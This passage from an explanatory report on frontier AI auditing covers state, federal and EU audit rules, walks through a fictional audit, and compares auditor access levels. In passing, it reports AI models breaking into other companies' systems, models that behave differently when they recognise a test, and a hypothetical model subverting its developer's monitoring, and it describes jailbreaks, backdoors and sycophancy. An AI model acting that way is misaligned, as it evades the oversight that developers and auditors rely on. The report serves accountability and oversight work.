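- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
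- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Act requires the audit to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". "Generally accepted auditing standards" is the American accounting profession's term for its rules on auditing financial statements, and frontier AI has no settled equivalent. The Act also does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. One auditor might spend a week reading documents and another three months interviewing staff, and both could report substantial compliance. Readers will have to judge how thorough each audit was from the description of its method.

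The Act requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. No state body has to approve the choice of auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. Officials can also ask for access to the report, but the developer may make redactions there too. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to meet other legal duties. It must describe the kind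 of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests. This is odd, because the audit provisions give officials no right to obtain one. The drafters apparently expected officials to get some unredacted reports anyway, perhaps during a lawsuit.

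Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer is liable if it fails to have the audit, publish or send a required document, report a critical safety incident, or comply with its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. A bad audit result can be evidence of a violation but is not itself one. For example, if the auditor reports that a developer skipped a test it promised in its framework, the violation is skipping the test.

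The fines are small relative to revenue. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the minimum at which the audit duty applies, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. Embarrassment in front of customers may influence developers more than the fine, which makes the redactions more important.

Under the Act, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, but the incident does not trigger an audit, and the state cannot order an extra one. If an auditor reports in January and a model subverts its developer's monitoring in February, nobody outside the company has to audit the failure until the next yearly round. Brundage and colleagues propose event-triggered reviews, which would cover such a case.

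### Federal bills

Under SB 315, the state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it contains equivalent or stricter requirements for incident reporting and independent third-party audits. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead of the state's, and breaking them counts as breaking the Illinois Act.

There was nothing suitable to designate by early December 2026. Neither the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) nor the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, had become law. The House text is a discussion draft dated 2 June that still has blanks where the bill's purpose and committee would go. Its title on frontier AI includes a subtitle on "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections".

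### California and Virginia

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires anyone to have an audit.

Part of the confusion comes from SB 813's history, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records version by version. The bill began as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep client records. Legislators replaced its contents with a scheme in which the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a company sued over an injury could use the certificate as a defence. They then weakened the defence to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut. They later dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI standards, then dropped the commission too. The summary on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026), still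 describes the commission, although the final text below it does not include one.

The final law gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 it must publish criteria for recognising independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It must consider at least an applicant's methods, technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also set up procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for instance after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

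The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help with the criteria. Where feasible, it should align the criteria with existing auditing standards and accept reports that companies already had prepared for similar purposes. Once recognised, each IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence.

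The final text of SB 813 is mostly about who may hold the title of independent verification organisation (IVO), and an IVO need not do compliance audits. This is narrower than CIO Dive's description of the bill as establishing how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments. That is fair if "framework" does not suggest an obligation, since the law expressly leaves companies free to develop and sell AI in California without such an assessment.

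The legal shield is now only a rule about evidence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A cautious developer might therefore pay for an audit before a launch, and that audit would be ad hoc in the strict sense. But an unfavourable report could be disclosed in the same lawsuit, so some companies may prefer not to commission one.

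AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. Earlier versions of the bill had a 2027 start. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation has put in place for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. The hospital's audit of its X-ray model against a private standard would probably not count.

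An auditor that registers must name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about how accurate or reliable its methods are. The agency publishes this information online with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct.

The law also requires the auditor to report the audit's scope and results, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and describe whether the company followed its own safety protocols on the matters under audit. The report must also disclose the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in access or evidence. California's version is better on this point than Illinois's, which requires a description of the method but does not expressly require the auditor to report what it was unable to see. However, the California auditor delivers the report to the company, and AB 1405 does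 not require either of them to publish it.

Registered auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not audit their own work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit. An earlier version of the law banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets an auditor join the company as soon as the audit work ends. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting both the independence and reporting requirements.

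The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the violation. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against accountants.

California will therefore have rules for auditors but little demand for audits. SB 53, its existing law on frontier developers, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework but does not require an outside audit of it. If the legislature later requires audits, it can draw on a register of auditors and a list of recognised IVOs. Until then, most of the auditors' work will come from companies that choose to be audited.

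Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), orders the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what other states do, and what a framework would cost. If it recommends a framework, it must also look at licensing IVOs. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

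Fathom (2026), which backed the measure, called Virginia the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation and reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. Such margins are easier to win for a study than for a requirement that costs companies money.

### The White House accord

There is no federal statute, so the main national commitment to outside audits is a voluntary two-page document that President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), an agency report that quotes and closely paraphrases the text, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

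The accord commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
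4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The phrase "operating as intended" makes the outside assessment fairly easy to pass, because the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring to flag only the most blatant attempts to get help with a weapon. If the monitor flags those, it is operating as intended, however many other attempts it misses. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the auditors' task as assessing whether AI systems themselves work as their designers intended. That would be a far bigger job. In webindia123's account of the text, the auditors assess only the controls.

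The words "or evaluator" also matter because they let a company satisfy the accord with an evaluation instead of an audit. It could hire a laboratory to test its safeguards and report the scores, without asking anyone to judge them against a standard.

None of the four layers includes publishing the standard or the report. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but the standards they have promised by the end of January 2027 are internal. An auditor who uses unpublished criteria can still be useful to the board, but customers won't know what the company passed. An easy remedy, which the accord does not prohibit, would be to audit the company against its published frontier AI framework.

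The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to the agreement's text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The agreement followed a series of incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems. The Straits Times reported that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

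The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reported deadlines for four central goals of the "nonbinding accord". According to Stan, besides hiring an auditor and setting minimum internal standards, each company is to form its internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

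A company that signs a contract with an auditor on December 31 meets the deadline even if the work doesn't start until spring. The audit is strictly ad hoc only if the contract calls for a single examination and a report.

Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment or what makes an assessor independent. It also has no rules on conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In her example, a firm that helped design a company's safety controls accepts a narrow brief to assess them and issues a favourable report. She wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work.

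Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors. Her objection is still sound, because the accord's provision on outside assessment addresses the subject only with the words "independent" and "external". Illinois prohibits financial interests and fees that depend on the result, and AB 1405 would bar registered auditors from assessing controls they had designed, at least in audits the law covers. Desai acknowledges that smaller developers may be unable to afford a more demanding process.

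### Audit duties and powers in the EU

The European Union requires scheduled audits and can also order an examination after a concern arises. Its main requirement for scheduled audits is Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms and search engines, those averaging at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including risks from recommendation algorithms, and the auditor checks whether they have done so. Much of the audit has little to do with AI, since it also covers matters such as how users can complain.

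The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is positive, the auditor adds recommendations and a timetable. The company then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but must then send regulators the complete one. Illinois officials, by contrast, receive the same sort of redacted copy as the public.

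The Digital Services Act can also require an ad-hoc audit. If the Commission decides that a company has broken the special rules for the largest platforms, the company must draw up a plan to remedy the breach. Under Article 75, the plan must include an independent audit of whether the company carried out its other measures.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act instead requires the provider to complete a conformity assessment, an examination of whether the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Although the obligation is permanent, the assessment is ad hoc in the strict sense because a launch or a major change triggers it.

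However, most providers will assess themselves, in first-party audits. For nearly all the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documents and then declares conformity. An outside "notified body" takes part mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, or when the system identifies or categorises people by their biometric features.

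Providers of biometric systems may choose to assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards, but they normally have to use a notified body if the relevant standards do not exist. The delay in technical standards would therefore lead to more outside scrutiny, but the EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, by which time more standards may be ready.

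General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no conformity assessment. Instead, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model itself in two situations:

- It suspects that a provider is not meeting its obligations, and the documents it has requested are not enough to settle the matter.
- It wants to investigate risks on a European scale from one of the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

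The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, including members of that panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose and the deadline. Before the request is made, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

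In the first situation, the examiners compare the provider's conduct with obligations already published in the Act. This is an ad-hoc audit in the strict sense, and the regulator, not the developer, chooses who carries it out. An investigation of risks may well be only an evaluation, since the Act sets no general threshold for how dangerous a model may be. In either case, a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined about $300 million for keeping the EU's experts out, while Illinois could fine it at most $1 million for a first failure to have its yearly audit.

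## How an audit runs, from engagement to report

Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans to launch a new model on 15 June. It hires an outside firm to check beforehand whether it has followed version 2.1 of its own frontier AI framework. Larkfield and the events below are fictional, but the stages are ones that auditors go through or researchers have proposed.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) would call this a compliance review, in which the reviewer checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework. Larkfield has not ordered an adequacy review, in which the reviewer would judge whether the framework is good enough to control the risk.

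### Agreeing the terms

The audit starts with a contract in which Larkfield and the auditor agree on the version of the framework, six weeks of work, a 10 June cut-off for evidence, and who may publish the report. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a light audit of one system, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

Without a stated cut-off date, readers will assume that the conclusion describes the company as it is when they read it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed four developers in a pilot. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the top that the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) remarked that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier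 but now seemed long.

Some audits fall through before a contract is signed. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that she most often loses work because companies' lawyers fear what she'd find. If an audit revealed a problem the company couldn't fix, the company could no longer claim ignorance. Homewood and colleagues raise a related worry that a company may order an ad-hoc review only when it expects to do well.

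Someone other than management can also start an audit. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of the company's risk reports. The Trust did not request one for the August report, according to thezvi.

Another weakness of tying an audit to a launch is that if the auditor finds a serious problem in the sixth week, Larkfield has to choose between postponing the launch and ignoring the finding. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies decide before the review which failures would delay which actions. Larkfield agrees in the contract to postpone the launch if it has failed or skipped any of its tests of whether the AI system helps with biological weapons. Homewood and colleagues warn that a company in this position may rush its repairs.

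### Choosing the scope

The auditor could examine the model alone, the product or the whole organisation. The product includes the filters, tools and monitoring that surround the model when customers use it. An audit of the organisation would add Larkfield's other models, its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make decisions.

An accurate conclusion about one of these can be wrong about another. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways to make it. An auditor may examine the best-behaved public model while the company runs a riskier one internally. The developer may loosen a filter after the audit. Or the public interface may be secure while the servers that store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are not. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

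A dispute over hiring software shows how this can happen even when the auditor states the scope honestly. HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded interviews and games. In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of it, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The highest scorers went on to an in-person interview, the lowest scorers were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

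ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) gives the steps of its HireVue audit. ORCAA read HireVue's documents, asked staff and outsiders how the software could fail them, ranked their concerns and agreed on remedies with the company. The outsiders included a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates.

HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little material, and the audit led to the discovery that this rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue checked that it had enough training data to score such answers automatically and began doing so, which closed the gap.

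ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also wrote that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It did not look at custom assessments, which HireVue builds around a client's own measures, such as sales or performance reviews. ORCAA also did not check that HireVue had made the repairs it reported.

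HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release on 12 January 2021. The company quoted the favourable sentence and named the type of assessment, but called it "a representative use case", which was the opposite of ORCAA's caveat.

*Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, an analysis from the US think tank Brookings, accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. It says that ORCAA examined documents but did not itself test HireVue's data or models, and that the audit left out the models most likely to produce biased results. HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup that the company had not limited ORCAA's access and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case to keep the discussion concrete. She said the chosen case overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through. HireVue also said it had made the report available, although VentureBeat reported that readers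 had to sign a legal agreement first.

ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case that would prompt hard questions. That is a sensible way to find problems but a poor way to choose a representative case. Passing the hardest case might have been reassuring about the rest, but the custom assessments may well have been harder. The audit gave no information about whether those assessments were biased, and a customer who had read only the press release would not have known that.

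Brookings contrasts this with an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, by researchers from Northeastern University. They examined seven models, some chosen at random from recent clients, without telling the company beforehand what the examination would involve. Random selection makes it harder for a company to submit only its best models, and gives auditors some basis for conclusions about the models they didn't examine.

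### The argument over limits

Companies have reasons for wanting narrow audits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes three jobs for outside assessors:

- In confirmation, they check the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods or examining the whole argument from evidence to conclusion.
- In robustness assessments, they test the model with methods of their own, including attempts to break its safeguards.
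- In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise that it lacks, for instance in biosecurity.

The Forum says its report does not cover AI auditing more broadly or assessments of regulatory compliance. Confirmation is still close to what Larkfield's auditor does, while supplementation is closer to consultancy because the assessors help design the tests.

The Forum argues that the depth of an assessment should depend on the risk. Rerunning every test takes a lot of time and computing power, and a targeted check may be enough for a model far below any dangerous threshold. The Forum also wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and wants training data and model weights protected. A detailed account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. The worry about leaks has some basis in other industries. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security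 incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

The developer would normally judge what is necessary before anyone knows what the audit will turn up. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should instead be free to adjust the scope during the audit, because some issues become visible only then. They warn that a narrow scope can let a company technically keep its commitments while leaving serious risks unexamined. Disagreements about access would go to an independent mediator so that they don't stall the audit.

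The two positions are partly compatible, because security limits can restrict how an auditor reads a document, for example only on a locked computer at the company's office, without restricting which questions the auditor may pursue. But an open-ended right to widen the audit would be hard on a developer with a launch date and a fixed budget, so the Forum's concern about cost remains.

Larkfield's contract covers the model and the product. As a compromise, the auditor may ask to add to the scope and Larkfield may refuse, but the auditor must report any refusal. In the third week, an engineer mentions that staff have been using an unfiltered version of the model since April. The framework applies to internal use too, so the auditor asks to include that version. Larkfield refuses because of the deadline, and the auditor records the refusal on the first page of the report.

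### Planning and gathering evidence

Next, the auditor turns the framework into a list of things to check. Homewood and colleagues describe two main ways to do this. The auditor can grade each commitment as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. Or the company can first translate its commitments into controls, which are specific, observable measures. If the company has promised to keep its safety argument accurate after launch, the controls might be two named people who monitor it and a quarterly review. The auditor then tests a random selection. This second approach gives clearer results, but a company that designs its own controls can choose ones it already meets.

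The plan for Larkfield covers many commitments. These three are enough to show how it works:

| Commitment | Evidence | Larkfield fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The chief safety officer approves a written risk assessment before launch | The signed approval, the assessment and an interview with the officer | The approval is missing or refers to another version of the model |
| The company runs all 12 of its biological-weapons tests on the version it will release | Test logs that identify the version | It skipped a test or ran it only on an earlier version |
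| Only staff who need the model's weights for their work can copy them | The list of 400 accounts with access, and a check of 25 chosen at random | Any of the 25 has no documented need |

A plan can leave out necessary checks, because an auditor short of time will be tempted to skip whatever is hard to check. It can also rely on too little evidence. If 20 of the 400 accounts should not have access, a random sample of 25 will include none of them about one time in four.

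Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers also list commitments that are too vague to test, so that the company can rewrite them. For example, Anthropic states in its 2025 policy that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions.

The auditor then reads documents, interviews people and runs or checks tests. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The documents included a draft critique of the report by one of Anthropic's teams, a kind of document an outsider would not know to ask for.

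Documents show how a company intends to work, which may differ from what its staff do. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily."

Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may also hold back information because they fear retaliation, have a financial stake in the launch or are unsure what a confidentiality agreement allows. They recommend private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear statement from management of what staff may tell the reviewer. How much an auditor can learn also depends on the kind of access they have and the strength of their tests.

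At Larkfield, the chief safety officer's approval is in order. The logs show that the company ran only 10 of the 12 biological-weapons tests on the release version and the other two on an earlier version. The security team won't hand over the list of accounts with access to the weights, because a thief could use it to choose targets. The auditor offers to read the list on a locked computer in Larkfield's office, but the company's lawyers do not approve this before the cut-off date.

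### Findings and materiality

The auditor now has three draft findings. Larkfield met its commitment on approval but not its commitment on testing. The auditor could not determine whether Larkfield met its commitment on access to the weights.

The auditor still has to decide how serious the testing failure is, which depends on the case. It is material if it could influence a decision by someone who relies on the report, such as Larkfield's board, which has to approve the launch, or a customer considering the model.

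Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on one of the tests. The earlier version scored 31% on a test about growing viruses and 47% on a test about producing toxins. Larkfield ran the other ten tests on both versions, and the additional training changed the scores by at most five percentage points.

- The virus score would have to rise by more than 19 points to cross the limit, almost four times the largest change on any other test. Skipping this test is a deviation, but probably not a material one.
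- The toxin score would cross the limit if it rose by more than three points. The release version might therefore need safeguards that it doesn't have, so this deviation is material.

The calculation is only a guide, since the extra training could have affected one subject more than the others. The auditor has to judge how likely that is and should explain the judgement in the report.

Real deviations also vary in seriousness. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days late in the first year of its policy, according to AI Productivity, a technology website. Such a delay matters a great deal if a company releases the model before the results are in, but hardly at all if no decision made in those three days depended on them.

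The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* contains the more serious allegation that OpenAI evaded its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the watchdog group argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. An auditor would first have to establish what the framework required. If it required those safeguards and they were missing, most auditors would call the deviation material.

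Small deviations can also add up to a material one. One late approval may be an oversight, but ten suggest that staff treat approval as a formality. Illinois auditors will have to make similar judgements when they report whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the state's law.

### The auditee's reply

Before signing, the auditor shows Larkfield the draft findings. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions. They also want the auditor to record the company's objections, so that these exchanges don't become private bargaining over the result.

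Larkfield objects to two findings. For the first, it produces a log showing that it had rerun the virus test on the release version and filed the results in the wrong folder. The auditor checks the version number and withdraws the finding. Larkfield also asks the auditor to describe the missing toxin test as "an opportunity for improvement". This request disputes the auditor's judgement rather than the facts, so the auditor notes it and leaves the finding as it is.

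Auditors disagree about how much of the draft a company should see. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits because the companies demanded to review them before publication. METR (2025) worked more collaboratively with Anthropic when reviewing its sabotage report, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. This can make both documents more accurate, but readers of the final versions can't easily tell which changes corrected errors and which were made under pressure.

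One solution is to publish the intermediate versions. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. An appendix describes how the two reviews differ.

### The signed conclusion

The lead auditor combines the findings into one conclusion and signs it. Financial auditors use four types, which transfer fairly easily to AI:

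- A clean conclusion means that the auditor had enough evidence and found no material deviation. The report may still list minor ones. Larkfield would get this if it had run the toxin test and shown the auditor the list of accounts.
- A qualified conclusion means that the company complied except in a stated respect. Either a deviation is material but confined to one area, or the auditor lacked evidence about one area.
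- An adverse conclusion means that the company did not comply. The deviations are both material and pervasive, so that the word "except" would mislead. Larkfield would deserve this if it had run most of its tests on the wrong version and nobody had approved the launch.
- A refusal to conclude, which accountants call a disclaimer of opinion, means that the auditor lacked evidence on so much that no overall judgement is possible. If Larkfield had withheld all its test logs, the auditor could not have called it compliant or non-compliant.

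Larkfield's auditor signs a qualified conclusion on 12 June. It states that, as of 10 June, the company had complied in all material respects with version 2.1 of its framework for the audited model and product, with two exceptions. The company had not run the toxin test on the release version, and the auditor could not determine whether the company had restricted access to the weights as promised.

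The signatory here treats access as one commitment among many. Another auditor might have refused to give a conclusion, reasoning that stolen weights would make every other safeguard useless. Both approaches are defensible, so an auditor has good reason to explain the choice.

Brundage and colleagues would treat the missing list more harshly. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, that is, to assume the evidence would have been unfavourable. They cite international and American accounting rules as precedents, but under those rules an auditor who can't get the evidence qualifies the opinion or disclaims it. An adverse inference would give companies a stronger reason to cooperate. It could also make Larkfield look careless when its security team had a plausible reason to refuse, so the accountants' approach seems fairer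 unless a company refuses repeatedly.

### Publication and follow-up

Larkfield's board receives the full report, and the contract and the law determine what everyone else receives. Homewood and colleagues describe choices ranging from complete silence to a detailed report with planned remedies. The nuclear industry keeps the results of its international peer reviews confidential, although a plant may announce that a review took place. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose publishing at least a summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. If the company writes the summary, the auditor would attest that it is fair. That check could have caught the word "representative" in HireVue's press release.

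Larkfield removes the test questions and a description of its filters from the public version. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions in the Opus 4.6 report by four criteria: their general scope, Anthropic's stated reasons, the balance between its interests and the public's, and whether the missing material was important. Larkfield's cuts would probably meet these criteria. Removing the two exceptions from the conclusion would not, because readers would mistake a qualified result for a clean one. A company's power to make such cuts also affects the auditor's independence.

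Under the contract, the skipped test delays the launch. Larkfield runs it on the release version and gets a score of 44%, below the limit. The auditor confirms the version number and adds a note to the report on 3 July, leaving the original finding in place. If the auditor had deleted that finding, readers would not have learned that Larkfield ran the test only after an outsider noticed it had been skipped.

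ORCAA's acceptance of HireVue's assurances shows how easily an auditor can skip this check. An auditor may also need to follow up when the company changes its documents. METR (2026), in its review of another Anthropic risk report, on AI that automates research, promised to publish a further update if changes in the final public version materially affected its opinions.

Larkfield launches the model three days later. Its lawyers still haven't let the auditor see the list of people who can copy the weights, and nobody outside the company has examined the unfiltered version its staff have used since April.

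## What auditors can see and what their tests can show

Larkfield's auditor could not determine who could copy the model's weights, because the company never produced the list of accounts. If Larkfield had offered only a login to the model, the auditor could not have reached a finding on any of the three commitments. A model's answers do not reveal whether an officer signed an approval or which version the company tested. An audit's conclusions are limited by the auditor's access and, when they concern the model's behaviour, by how much test results can prove.

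### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and can retrain the model. Grey-box access is in between, and might let an auditor see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, for example. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor information about how the company built and uses the system.

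Splitting up that last category gives five sources of evidence:

- Queries show how the system responds to whatever the auditor thinks of asking. One harmful answer proves that a failure is possible, but no number of harmless answers proves that it is impossible.
- Weights and activations let the auditor search more efficiently. The auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, or retrain it on a few examples to see whether a dangerous skill remains beneath its refusals.
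- Training records help the auditor trace a fault to its cause. They may also reveal that the test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score means little.
- Documents such as approvals, incident reports and internal test results show what the company knew and decided. They also tell the auditor which tests would only repeat the company's own.
- Staff can explain how people made decisions in practice and mention things that nobody wrote down.

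An engineer revealed that Larkfield's staff had been using an unfiltered version of its model since April. An auditor with a complete copy of the model would not have learned this.

### Why queries alone fall short

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had relied mainly on queries. The paper Casper and colleagues published that month gives several reasons why this was not enough.

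A language model accepts so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny share of them and has to guess which ones matter. Auditors who work this way tend to miss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If Larkfield's product refuses a request for help with a toxin, the auditor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

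Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Querying the model only lets the auditor collect examples of even-handed answers. If the auditor can also see the model's activations, they can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than examples of even-handed answers, although the classifier might have failed because it was a poor one.

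*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as a minimum level of access for auditors. It argues that they provide concrete evidence about the actual system, work on any type of model, and carry less risk of leaks than deeper access. It also states that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee no longer holds for some models, which now behave differently when they recognise a test.

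Developers object to deeper access mainly because someone might leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's own servers, where they can work with the weights without copying them. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work inside nuclear facilities. Neither approach is foolproof, because some intermediate calculations would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone has to decide which requests are too revealing. The technology is also at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected hardware to keep the model secret from the evaluator and the tests secret from the developer, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

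What auditors can find also depends on when they get access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it is working towards that role, but the point about timing applies to any audit triggered by a launch.

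### Testing the auditors

Nobody knows all the flaws of a real model, so it is hard to tell which kinds of access help auditors find them. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it.

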